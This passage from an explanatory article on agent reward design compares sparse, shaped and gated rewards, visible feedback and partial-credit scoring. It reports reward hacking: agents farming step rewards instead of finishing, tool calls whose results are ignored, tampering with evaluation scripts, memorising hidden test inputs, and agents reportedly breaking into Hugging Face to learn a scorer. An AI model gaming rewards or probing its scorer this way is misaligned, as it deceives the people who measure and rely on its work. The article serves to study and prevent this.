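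With the sparse reward, the agent received 1 for stopping with all the visible tests passing. The shaped version added eight small rewards and penalties meant to encourage careful checking. The agent received 0.02 for the first test run after each edit, 0.05 for every test that no longer failed, 0.05 for a new valid test, and another 0.10 if the new test exposed a bug. It lost small amounts for mistakes such as repeating an action or stopping without testing.

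On 29 held-out problems, the agent trained with the sparse reward repaired about 74% of the programs. With the shaped reward, all five training runs ended at 0%. The shaped agent spent 31% of its steps running tests, compared with under 10% for the sparse agent, and chose to stop on 4% of steps. Its episodes averaged 14.5 steps, more than twice as long as the sparse agent's.

The size of the rewards made stopping unattractive. Each new test that exposes a bug earns a total of 0.15, so seven of them earn more than a finished repair. Fixing the program ends this reward, because a test can expose the bug only while the bug is still there. The reward for tests that no longer fail can also be gamed, because the scheme subtracts nothing when an edit makes more tests fail. An agent could collect it repeatedly by breaking and repairing the program, although this one probably didn't, since it edited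 less often than the others.

In an earlier version, the agent earned 0.02 for every test run after an edit. The project had already closed that loophole by rewarding only the first run, but this didn't prevent the collapse. The project never removed the rewards one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them caused it.

On a smaller set of ten problems, four of the five shaped runs reached success rates of 80% to 90% early in training, then collapsed to zero. Someone who had stopped training before the collapse would have concluded that the shaped reward worked. An exploit can appear late because the agent first has to discover that collecting the small rewards yields more reward than finishing.

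This student demonstration used one set of rewards in one small environment, with a very simple agent and a short training run, so it can't establish how often the problem occurs with larger agents. The 0% score may also include programs that the agent repaired but never submitted, because success required it to stop. But the actions have readable names, so the shift from stopping to testing is easy to see.

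### Paying step rewards only after success

All of these exploits earn reward in episodes that fail. A designer can therefore use gating, which withholds the step rewards unless the final result is correct.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used a gate to train a model that judges other models' work. The model reads two long answers to a question, searches Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature for evidence, and picks the better answer. Its reward is

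$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\text{sign}(R_{\text{answer}})\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if it picks the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and $R_{\text{tool}}$ rewards it for choosing suitable search tools. The sign function is 1 when $R_{\text{answer}}$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so a wrong judgement earns nothing, however well the model searched. The weight λ was 0.5.

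The researchers then changed the reward to see what each part did:

- When they removed the tool reward, the model became lazy. It avoided searching, gave shorter responses and judged less accurately.
- When they kept the tool reward but removed the gate, the model searched far too much, both during training and afterwards. The total reward in this version ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, so the model could earn 0.5 for its choice of tools while getting the judgement wrong.
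- When they kept the gate and doubled the weight of the tool reward, accuracy didn't change significantly.

In this case, the intermediate reward was useful, and the gate kept the model from exploiting it. However, the model only compares two answers, a narrower task than a customer-service exchange, and the evidence about how much it searched is mostly descriptive.

A gate doesn't stop an agent from padding an episode that it goes on to complete. The table below returns to the look-up reward of 0.05, with an exchange that takes ten steps and includes four different look-ups:

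| What the agent does | Paid every time | Paid once | Paid every time, if the exchange succeeds | Paid once, if the exchange succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the exchange in ten steps | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Repeats look-ups for 50 steps | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats look-ups, then completes the exchange | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Makes the four look-ups, then quits | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

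Giving the reward only once removes the reason to repeat look-ups, and the gate removes the reward for quitting early. Only the scheme in the last column does both. It still gives the same total reward whether an agent takes 10 steps or 50, so a designer who cares about speed needs a discount factor below 1 or a small penalty for each step.

In training, gating brings back one of the problems that step rewards were supposed to solve. Every failed attempt scores 0, however far it got, so a group in which every attempt fails gives GRPO no training signal. When some attempts succeed, the gated rewards can still train the agent to favor the better successes, so gating suits an agent that already succeeds some of the time.

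A gate also doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time and earns no tool reward, while another succeeds 70% of the time and earns the full 0.5 whenever it succeeds. Their average totals are 0.9 and 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, so the less successful policy scores higher. If the gated rewards could add at most 0.2, the less successful policy would average 0.84 and score lower.

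Another way to prevent padding is to change how the training algorithm combines the step rewards. According to Yang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues identified summing the step scores as a main cause of reward hacking in process reward models for reasoning, and reduced it substantially by taking the minimum of the remaining scores instead. Fifty steps that each score 0.05 add up to 2.5, but their minimum is 0.05, and adding another step cannot raise it.

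The minimum makes sense when every step gets a quality score and one bad step can ruin the result. It wouldn't work for the five subgoals in the exchange example, where most steps earn nothing even in a perfect episode and the minimum would almost always be 0.

### Tool calls that don't affect the answer

An agent can also go through the motions of a useful step when the reward doesn't pay for that step directly. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied research agents, which answer questions by searching the web and other sources. The usual reward for such an agent is

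$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

The format part of the reward checks that the agent's output has the right structure, including properly written tool calls, and the answer part checks the final answer. Neither checks whether the agent used its search results. An agent that already knows the answer, or can guess it, may run a search, ignore the results and still receive the full reward.

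Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking and describe two signs of it. One is that the agent settles on a single tool or a fixed pattern of calls, whatever the question. They measured this with entropy, which is high when an agent spreads its calls evenly across its tools and low when it concentrates them on a few. Entropy fell during training for DeepResearcher, an existing system. This is weak evidence by itself, because an agent might also concentrate on one tool after learning that the tool is the best.

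The other, more convincing sign is that the agent's reasoning and answer stay the same when someone changes the search results in a way that ought to matter, which means the search wasn't contributing anything.

To prevent tool-call hacking, the researchers added rewards for using evidence. Every search result gets an ID. In its next step, the agent has to state whether the results were helpful and, if they were, cite the ones it is relying on. It earns 1 if the statement is in the right format, the cited results exist, and the citations are consistent with whether it called the results helpful. Otherwise, it loses 1. The environment averages these scores over the steps after the first, so an agent can't raise its total by making more searches.

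An agent can game the citation reward in three ways. It can declare every result unhelpful, cite nothing, and still get full marks, because citing nothing is consistent with finding nothing helpful. It can also cite real results that it never used. Finally, an agent that answers without searching gets 0 for citations, so it can raise its reward by running one pointless search and then writing a correctly formatted statement.

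The researchers therefore added another reward that tests whether the agent's judgment depends on the evidence. After the agent calls a result helpful, the environment damages the supporting evidence and measures how much the agent's probability of saying "helpful" falls. A large fall earns a high reward. An agent that says "helpful" out of habit earns little, because damaging the evidence barely changes that probability. This reward is much harder to fake than a citation, but it doesn't directly test the agent's final answer. A separate reward measures whether the final answer is consistent with the retrieved evidence.

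Training starts with most of the weight on these process rewards and gradually shifts it to the correctness of the answer. The agent gets frequent guidance while it is learning to search, and the rewards it might learn to exploit matter less later on. Ma and colleagues report that their method reduces tool-call hacking and makes tool use more adaptable. Fading out the process rewards brings back some of the original risk, since a correct answer doesn't show that the agent used its evidence.

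### Are sparse rewards harder to hack?

Two surveys from 2026 lean in opposite directions on whether sparse rewards are harder to hack. Yang and colleagues argue that they are, because they give the agent fewer things to exploit. Each added reward is another number the agent can try to raise without doing the task. The look-up reward is an example, since an agent would have no reason to open an order 50 times without it.

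They also warn that step rewards for reasoning can teach a model to imitate careful thought without reasoning any better, for instance by adding words that usually connect the steps of an argument.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) recommends more detailed rewards because they are harder to exploit. A check on the final answer gives the same score to a valid proof, a lucky guess and a fabricated argument that reaches the correct answer. If guessing or fabricating is easier than reasoning, training will favour it. Feedback on individual steps can penalise the invalid ones even when the final answer is correct.

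Each survey acknowledges part of the other's case. Yang and colleagues accept that a sparse reward can produce models that are right for the wrong reasons. Wang and colleagues describe how models learn to exploit the judges and reward models that often supply the more detailed feedback.

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether the extra information *adds* reward or *restricts* it. τ-bench's sparse reward gives 1 to an agent that makes the correct exchange without asking the customer to confirm. A designer can use a check for confirmation in either way:

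| Episode | Sparse reward | Add 0.2 for confirmation | Require confirmation for any reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct exchange, confirmed | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Correct exchange, not confirmed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Confirmed, then no exchange | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Adding 0.2 for asking gives the agent a reason to ask, as advocates of detailed rewards would expect, but it also rewards an agent that asks and then does nothing, which is the concern behind sparse rewards. Requiring confirmation instead closes the original loophole without rewarding failed episodes, though the agent then gets no credit for asking until it can also complete an exchange.

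The requirement works only if the check is accurate. If a language-model judge decides whether the customer said "yes", an agent might learn to write a message that makes an unclear reply look like agreement, and so earn the full 1 for a violation that the designer thinks is ruled out. But it would also have earned 1 under the original reward, without having to fool the judge. A faulty check does more harm when it rejects good episodes, since a correct exchange can score 0 if the customer agrees in an unusual way.

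Training can also find exploits more easily with step rewards than with sparse rewards. An agent that happens to open an order twice immediately earns 0.05 more than one that opens it once, so training can discover the exploit gradually. With a sparse reward, an incomplete exploit usually earns nothing. For example, an agent that tries to rewrite the tests it is supposed to pass is rewarded only if the rewritten tests pass. A successful exploit of the final check, however, gets the same score as a genuine success, so the agent's pass rate is high too. Collecting look-up rewards is easier to notice because the agent's reward is high while its pass rate is low.

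There is little direct evidence on which kind of reward agents hack more often. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that giving a coding model credit for each test passed, instead of all-or-nothing credit, did not significantly change how much it hacked its reward.

An agent can also game an outcome check when there is no per-step reward. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that quietly tampers with the evaluation scripts instead of solving the problem. If the tampering works, the agent receives the same sparse reward as it would for correct code.

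## What changes when the agent can see its reward

The exploits described so far mostly develop during training, as the algorithm changes the agent's weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour). In an ordinary evaluation the weights are fixed, but an agent that can see its reward can still use that reward to choose its next action.

The environment returns the reward to the harness, the program that runs the agent, and the harness either includes it in the prompt or leaves it out.

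### Feedback as information about the answer

Suppose an agent has to open a lock with a four-digit code and knows nothing about the code. If the only feedback is whether the whole code is right, the agent may need 10,000 guesses. If the feedback marks each digit right or wrong, the agent needs at most ten, because it can start with 0000, keep the digits that are right, and raise the others by one each time.

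An agent can learn almost as much from a single number. If the reward is the share of correct digits, the agent can change one digit at a time and see whether the reward changes. This takes at most 34 guesses.

Information theory gives a way to compare these kinds of feedback. If the possible responses to a guess have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the response carries on average

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

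bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The whole code contains 13.3 bits.

| Feedback after each guess | Information from the first guess | Most guesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole code right or wrong | 0.0015 bits | 10,000 |
| Share of digits that are right | 1.16 bits | 34 |
| Each digit marked right or wrong | 1.88 bits | 10 |

With a limit of ten guesses, an agent that doesn't know the code opens the lock 0.1% of the time under pass/fail feedback and 100% of the time when it sees which digits are right. If the final test used a second lock with a different code and no feedback, a single guess would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it, regardless of the feedback the agent had seen on the first lock.

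Feedback also has to arrive while the agent can still act on it. For example, if a combination lock jams after one wrong guess, showing the agent which digits were correct can't help it open the lock.

In the exchange example, suppose the shop stocks 12 variants of the keyboard, and the environment gives the 0.2 for finding the replacement when the agent opens the right variant's record. An agent that ignores the customer's description and picks at random is right about 8% of the time. If it can see the reward, it can always find the right keyboard by opening records until the 0.2 appears. Similarly, if the customer says "I suppose that could work" and the 0.2 for confirmation doesn't appear, the missing reward indicates that the agent should ask again.

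The reward for the final write comes too late to help the agent, because the shop allows only one exchange per order. A sparse reward also comes too late to guide the agent during the episode, but it can inform another attempt if the harness lets the agent see that it failed and retry the same task.

### Early tests with feedback

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) gave models coding requests, ran each command they wrote and returned the output. In a set-up called "Try Again", the model also saw a reward between 0 and 1 after every command and was told in the prompt that a higher number meant the answer was closer to correct. The episode ended when the reward reached 1 or after ten turns. The paper compared this set-up with a single attempt without feedback.

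| Model and task | One attempt | Up to ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, database questions | 9.1% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4, Linux commands | 34.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5, database questions | 10.5% | 47.3% |
| GPT-3.5, database questions with the table layout supplied | 67.9% | 72.8% |

Most of the jump from 9.1% to 73.7% probably has nothing to do with the reward. With ten turns, a model could look up the table names that it had to guess when it had only one attempt. When the researchers supplied the table layout in advance, GPT-3.5 gained only 4.9 points from the extra turns. Even that gain combines the effects of error messages, repeated attempts, the visible reward and a harness that stopped at the first correct answer.

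Another InterCode set-up, based on a prompting method called ReAct, hid the reward and let the model decide when to submit. GPT-3.5 did better on database questions (58.7%, against 47.3% with "Try Again") and much worse on Linux commands (20.5%, against 46.5%). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the reward either, because the ReAct prompt also asked for written reasoning and included worked examples.

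One of the Linux tasks shows how a score can help with an unclear request. It asked the model to "count md5sum" of all the Python files in a folder (an md5sum is a short fingerprint of a file's contents). The model answered with a count, 4, but the reference answer was a single fingerprint calculated from the fingerprints of all the files. Without a score, the model could reasonably have stopped at 4. Because it could see its score, it could tell that 4 was wrong and tried other readings of the request, but it ran out of turns.

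*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made a cleaner comparison. It tested 20 models on 586 problems in reasoning, coding and household tasks, with up to five turns and two proposed answers per problem. In the basic condition, the only feedback on an answer was the message "Your answer is wrong" after a failed first proposal. In the other, GPT-4 also played a helpful user and commented on the model's work. The tools and turn limit stayed the same, so the difference in results measures the value of the comments.

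With GPT-4's comments, GPT-3.5 rose from 36.2% to 51.4%, and the open models gained between 1.7 and 17.2 points. GPT-4 did not improve when it commented on its own work, going from 69.5% to 68.8%.

The comments also changed the ranking. Claude 2 led GPT-3.5 by 39.9% to 36.2% without them, but GPT-3.5 led by 51.4% to 50.0% with them. Both gaps are small, but showing every model the same kind of feedback can change the ranking because some models make better use of it.

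Bad feedback can lower an agent's score. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's comments with those of other models, GPT-3.5's success rate fell by 10.4 points with comments from a long-context version of GPT-3.5 and by 14.0 points with comments from Llama 2 70B Chat. Comments from CodeLlama 34B Instruct raised the rate by 3.2 points, even though that model solved far fewer problems than GPT-3.5. A score obtained with a simulated helper therefore depends on both the agent and the helper.

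MINT also reports gains of roughly 1 to 8 points for each extra turn of tool use. The selection of problems exaggerates these gains somewhat, because the researchers removed problems that GPT-3.5 could solve within two turns. They also removed multiple-choice questions with fewer than four options, since a model with two tries could often guess the answer.

### Learning from a number in the prompt

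More recent work uses only numerical rewards as feedback. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put a model's previous attempts and their rewards into its prompt, then asked it to try again. Some prompts asked for a completely different answer and others for one with a higher reward. Researchers call this kind of improvement in-context reinforcement learning because it comes from the rewards in the prompt, without changes to the model's weights.

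One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems over 50 attempts with this method. It solved 49% with 50 independent attempts, even though the researchers used the true answer checker to pick the best one. Both figures count a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so neither measures the chance that a single answer is correct.

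GPT-4.1 itself produced the rewards in this experiment by rating how likely each step was to lead to 24, so the rewards contained no information from an answer key. The gain must have come from better use of what the model could already work out, and a model could do the same in a real task without an answer key.

In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, the rewards came from the game itself, which awards up to 100 points for completing subgoals. GPT-4.1 mini's best attempts averaged 88 points with this method, compared with 75 for the best of several independent attempts and 83 when the model wrote criticisms of its own work. The game's points served as both the feedback and the final score.

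Song and colleagues print part of a prompt from this game that shows what the model learns from the per-step rewards. The task is to change water from one state of matter to another. In a failed attempt recorded in the prompt, the model earned 3 points for moving to the bathroom and 66 for focusing on the water in the toilet. In the next attempt, it began with the same two actions, earned the same 69 points, and then failed to boil or freeze anything. The model can easily repeat valuable actions when it sees how many points each one earned, but in a new experiment nobody would have labelled the valuable actions.

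Another experiment comes close to isolating how much a model can learn from its score. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini only the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. After each attempt, the model saw a score for how much of the real abstract's wording it had reproduced. It reached 0.59 after 200 rounds, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts and 0.45 and 0.46 for two methods based on written self-criticism.

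Song and colleagues present this as evidence that the model learns from reward, which seems right. But in an evaluation of what the model knows about those papers, the 0.59 would be misleading. The model recovered part of a hidden text by trying words and watching the score, much as an agent could find the lock's code. (The measure doesn't penalise extra words, so longer abstracts may account for some of the gain.)

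Performance fell in the Game of 24 and the other main tasks when the researchers removed the numerical rewards. They also assigned random rewards to old answers and measured the activity of attention heads in the open model Qwen3-32B. These components determine how strongly the model draws on each part of the prompt. The activity of 29% of the heads they examined correlated with the reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

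Showing a model its rewards doesn't always produce the best results. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B solved 80.0% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, when it could see rewards, and 83.3% when it criticised and revised its own answers.

### When the visible score rises and the work doesn't improve

A model that can raise its score without changing its weights can also do so when the score is a flawed measure. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, therefore distinguishes reward hacking during training from reward hacking during use, which researchers call in-context reward hacking.

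In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied reward hacking in the editing of college application essays. One copy of a model acted as the author and another as the judge, giving comments and scores from 1 to 10. The author revised each essay five times. Human readers then scored every version with the same rubric, and each reader saw only one version of any essay.

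When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the essays, its scores rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric where human and model scores kept rising together. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but human readers rated its later essays higher than its earlier ones.

However, it isn't clear that the author was exploiting the judge. A fresh copy of the model that hadn't seen the earlier conversation gave the essays scores close to the human ones, so much of the inflation came from the original judge having read the earlier drafts and its own advice. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different amounts of the history. An evaluator can easily avoid this problem by taking the final score from a judge that played no part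 in the editing.

A rising score can hide damage to something it doesn't measure. Pan and colleagues describe a concurrent study by another team in which a model that rewrote tweets to get more engagement also made them more toxic.

More recent models have similar problems with faulty feedback. *COBALT* (2026) gave coding models incorrect test cases. The models could edit only their own programs, not the tests, so passing a wrong test could mean writing a wrong program. Even the latest models at the time did this many times. Training on examples with faulty tests reduced some of the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

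Correct tests can mislead too, if they cover only part of the task. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features as often as their budget allowed. The researchers then tested the programs with hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly every agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how its attempts were organised.

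Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, which is too broad. Some of it clearly was reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But features are harder to combine than to build separately, so an agent making an honest attempt could also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with either explanation. More rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew.

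The experiment shows that a nearly perfect score on the visible tests is weak evidence that these programs work well. It doesn't show that the visible tests made the programs worse, because it didn't include agents that worked without them. Those agents might have done worse on both sets of tests.

Hiding the score from the prompt doesn't stop an agent from looking for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that when agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

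### When visible feedback belongs in the test

Hiding all feedback would also make many tests unrealistic. Programmers run their code, read the error messages and check the code against a test suite. An evaluation that prevented an agent from doing this would underestimate how useful the agent is at work. Some jobs also supply a numerical score. An engineer trying to make a program faster can time it after every change, and the measured time is what the engineer wants to reduce. An agent that learns well from numbers has an advantage in such a job, and a test should let it use that advantage.

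Some feedback is available only because a benchmark has an answer key. Real database software reports that a table doesn't exist, but not that a valid query is 60% correct. InterCode's "Try Again" agents received both kinds of message. The error messages belong in a realistic test of database work, but when agents also see their score, the test measures how well they do with help that most users couldn't provide.

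Customer service falls somewhere in between. A customer who sees the wrong keyboard may well say so, and an agent should be able to use the reply. A visible reward of 0.2 gives similar information before the agent has shown the customer anything, without the risk that the customer is mistaken or loses patience. Replacing the customer's reply with the reward would therefore make the job easier, even though both can lead the agent to the same keyboard.

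A researcher may still have good reason to show the agent an artificial reward. Song and colleagues, for example, tested whether models can learn from numbers, which requires a visible reward. But it would be a mistake to report the result as the model's ability to do the task without seeing the reward.

### What a report needs to say

A reader can't interpret a score from such a test without knowing what the agent saw, how often it saw it, and whether the final check was separate from the feedback. The experiments above differ on all of these:

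| Experiment | What the agent saw | How often | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode, "Try Again" | Command output and a score from 0 to 1 | Every turn, up to ten | The same score |
| MINT, basic condition | "Your answer is wrong" | At most once | The same check for correctness |
| Game of 24 | The model's own ratings of its steps | After each of up to 50 attempts | A program that checks the arithmetic |
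| ScienceWorld | Points for subgoals | After each attempt | The same points |
| Essay editing | A judge's comments and scores | Before each of five revisions | Human readers |
| SpecBench | Tests of individual features | Repeatedly during the work | Hidden tests of combined features |

"The agent received feedback" is too vague a description of what it saw. In the lock example, an agent that starts without knowing the code can have a pass rate of 0.1% or 100%, depending on whether it sees a pass/fail message or a mark for each digit. The number of attempts and the rule for counting them can also change the pass rate. If one success in 50 attempts counts as a pass, the report should say who or what would recognise the successful attempt in real use. It should also say whether the harness stops the agent as soon as it succeeds, since an agent working alone has to judge when it has finished.

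A final check can depend on the same information as the per-step rewards even when it runs on separate code. In the exchange example, the subgoal rewards and the final database comparison both rely on the same annotated answer, so an agent that finds the right keyboard by watching for the 0.2 reward will also pass the database check. To find out whether the agent can identify the right keyboard without that feedback, the evaluator has to give it a new customer and hide the rewards.

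The most direct way to measure the effect of a visible reward is to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the reward in its prompt, keeping the tools, turn limit and stopping rule the same. If the agent completes 70% of exchanges with the reward and 45% without it, 45% is the better estimate of how it would do in a shop that has no such reward.

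## How partial credit changes measured performance

Suppose an agent meets each of the five exchange subgoals 90% of the time, and a mistake on one doesn't affect the others. Its mean partial credit is 0.90, but it completes the exchange only when it meets all five, which happens in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of episodes. On a task with twenty such subgoals, its mean partial credit would still be 0.90, but it would complete the task in only 12% of episodes.

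| Chance of getting each step right | Mean partial credit | Five-step tasks completed | Twenty-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 95% | 82% |

Raising an agent's per-step success rate from 90% to 99% adds only 0.09 to its partial credit but makes it almost seven times as likely to finish a twenty-step task. Raising the rate from 80% to 90% adds slightly more partial credit, but the agent still fails most long tasks. The pass rate can therefore stay near zero while agents steadily improve, and then climb quickly.

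The table assumes independent steps. If the first mistake ends all progress, the completion figures stay the same, but mean partial credit at 90% per step falls to 0.74 for five steps and 0.40 for twenty. If the agent gets every step right in 90% of episodes and every step wrong in the rest, completion rate and mean partial credit are both 0.90 at any episode length. Converting one measure into the other therefore requires knowing how the agent's mistakes cluster.

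When a completed task scores exactly 1, the two measures are related by

$$\text{mean score} = P + (1-P)\,F$$

where $P$ is the pass rate and $F$ is the average score of the failed attempts. The mean score can't be lower than the pass rate, and the whole difference between them comes from failures.

High scores on failed attempts can therefore reverse a ranking, as they did for the two exchange agents compared earlier. An agent that completes three of ten tasks and gets nothing on the rest has a mean score and a pass rate of 0.30. An agent that scores 0.60 on every task but finishes none has a mean score of 0.60 and a pass rate of zero.

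### Reversals among real agents

Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ClawForge*, tested seven models on 362 command-line tasks, many of which started with something stale, half-finished or contradictory already in place. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, 45.3%, but its partial credit of 0.787 was only the fifth highest. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest partial credit, 0.824, and came fourth in completions with 40.6%. (The gap in completions is about 17 tasks, so a different sample of tasks might change the order.)

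In one group of tasks, the agent has to remove an outdated to-do item, create a corrected one and add a matching calendar event. The best model completed about 17% of these tasks. In many attempts, the agent found the outdated item and began to replace it but didn't complete every step. An agent that adds the new item and leaves the old one earns partial credit, but the user now has two conflicting instructions, which may be worse than having only the old one.

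Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, ran four models eight times each on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In half of the tasks, the agent gets a single assignment. In the other half, it also works with a simulated manager who supplies information, approves payments and changes instructions. On the single-assignment tasks, Gemini 4 Argon had the higher mean reward and Claude Opus 5.5 had the higher pass rate:

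| | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with no reward | 95 | 112 |
| Attempts with partial reward | 28 | 4 |
| Attempts with full reward | 77 | 84 |
| Pass rate | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| Mean reward | 0.513 | 0.438 |

Gemini's lead comes entirely from 28 partial-credit attempts, which averaged about 0.91. Their rewards are this high because Bank-World gives zero to any attempt that fails a mandatory requirement, so mostly near-complete work earns partial credit. However, the 95% intervals for mean reward are 0.363 to 0.662 for Gemini and 0.282 to 0.596 for Opus, which overlap too much to establish that either model is better.

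### Percentages that measure different things

Pass rates and partial scores are both percentages, so it is easy to compare them by mistake. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) gave web agents 110 tasks that each end in a document, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Each task has several checkpoints, such as a finished title slide, and each checkpoint has several checks, such as the title's colour. The table gives the paper's four measures for Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which ran Claude Opus 4.7, and for GPT-5.5 in an open-source harness with screenshots.

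| Measure | Comet | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with every check passed | 2.7% | 0% |
| Checkpoints with every check passed | 35.4% | 21.8% |
| Checks passed, averaged by checkpoint | 70.0% | 49.5% |
| Checks passed, averaged by task | 64.7% | 46.7% |

Comet leads on all four, but comparing its score of 2.7% with GPT-5.5's 49.5% would make GPT-5.5, the weaker agent, look about 18 times better.

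Comet's 70% also overstates how useful its work was. One of its slide decks passed more than half of its checks (0.54 or 0.59, depending on the averaging), but it was so visually messy that Gill and colleagues considered it practically unusable. The share of fully passed checkpoints for the same deck was 0.14, which reflected its poor quality much better.

On tasks like these, with about 25 checks each, a pass rate compounds the checker's mistakes as well as the agent's. If a checker wrongly failed 5% of correct steps at random, a perfect slide deck would pass all 25 checks only 28% of the time, while its partial credit would still average 0.95. Gill and colleagues made sure that each checker accepts a reference solution, but an expert who reviewed 100 verdicts agreed with only 82% of them. Some of the failures that keep the pass rate below 3% may therefore be checker errors.

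### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

Partial credit is most useful on benchmarks that agents almost never complete, such as *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*. Its 46 terminal tasks span nine fields and include repairing a climate-data pipeline, fixing bugs in a processor design and playing chess against a superhuman program. The standard time limit is 90 minutes. When the run ends, a grader inside the task's container takes a weighted average of the subtask scores, much like the progress score on the synthetic websites. A subtask score can be a yes-or-no check, the closeness of a reproduced result to its target, or the share of game levels that the agent cleared. Subtasks have equal weights by default, but the final goal sometimes has a higher weight.

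The agent can see a few public checks of file formats and simple examples, but these add little to the reward, which comes mostly from hidden tests with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values and added noise. An agent that hard-codes the answers to the public examples therefore can't score well. The designers' solution has to score 1.0 on the full hidden set.

Seventeen models each attempted every task once, for a total of 782 runs. Grok 4.5 had the highest mean reward, at 0.51. It scored at least 0.95 on 28.3% of tasks and a perfect 1.0 on 19.6%, so it averaged about 0.39 on the tasks where it fell short of 1.0. Ten models never reached 1.0.

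The researchers claim on this basis that dense grading is necessary to rank models. Under pass/fail scoring with a threshold of 1.0, those ten models tie at zero. A threshold of 0.95 would also discard the differences among the 62.8% of runs that scored between 0.05 and 0.95. Kimi K2.6, for example, passed nothing at 0.95, but it came close five times and reached 0.94 once.

The evidence supports a weaker claim. The ten-way tie depends on the strictest possible threshold. At 0.95, only two models have no passes, although most of the others still tie in groups of two to five. Partial credit breaks these ties, but perhaps not reliably. The four models with exactly one pass have mean rewards from 0.27 to 0.32, based on one run per task and reported without error bars. If we guess that the difference between two models' scores on the same task has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error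 of the gap between their means over 46 tasks is 0.3/√46, or 0.044, so the 0.05 gap between the highest and lowest of these four means could easily be luck.

Mean reward not only breaks ties in pass rate but also sometimes ranks models in a different order, since the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.74. Having more possible values doesn't make the mean reward's ranking correct. In the chess task, for example, an agent earns credit for surviving longer before checkmate. This is a reasonable way to compare losing players, but an agent can survive longer without coming closer to a win.

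DeepSeek-V4-Pro may also have been at a disadvantage in the ranking, because the researchers used it to calibrate the tasks. They ran it repeatedly and adjusted the design until the tasks were hard but still solvable in principle. Choosing tasks because they defeat a particular model can make that model look weaker than its rivals.

Partial credit is more convincing here as a way to diagnose failures. Of the 660 failed runs whose endings were classified, 79% ended because the agent ran out of time. (The pass counts imply 732 failures, so this breakdown seems to leave some out.) Each model's average reward in the runs that timed out was between 0.10 and 0.35, so most of these agents weren't about to finish.

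In 14 runs, the agent stopped voluntarily with a score of at least 0.75 but without passing. Extra time wouldn't have helped unless the agent had also rechecked its work. Seven different models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87, each with about 20 minutes left. The researchers blame poor judgment about when to stop, but such similar scores across seven models are also a reason to check the task's instructions and hidden tests for faults.

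### When partial credit doesn't separate strong models

Partial credit usually stops at 1, the score of a complete or reference solution, which is a serious limitation once good agents can match the reference. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, scored existing runs from five benchmarks in several ways. One was pass/fail against a reference, such as the median human's result. Another gave partial credit only up to the reference, and a third kept adding credit above it, up to a score of 3.

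They compared the scoring rules with two measures. The first is the number of tiers among the top ten models, where a model starts a new tier if it is significantly worse than the leader of the tier above. More tiers mean a finer ranking. The second is a saturation index,

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = n^{1/4}\,\frac{\bar d}{\sigma_d}$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean gap between the first and fifth models, $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of their differences across tasks, and $n$ is the number of tasks. With 40 tasks, a mean gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, $S$ is about 0.50. A value near 1 means that the top five are within noise of one another, and a value near 0 means that they are clearly separated.

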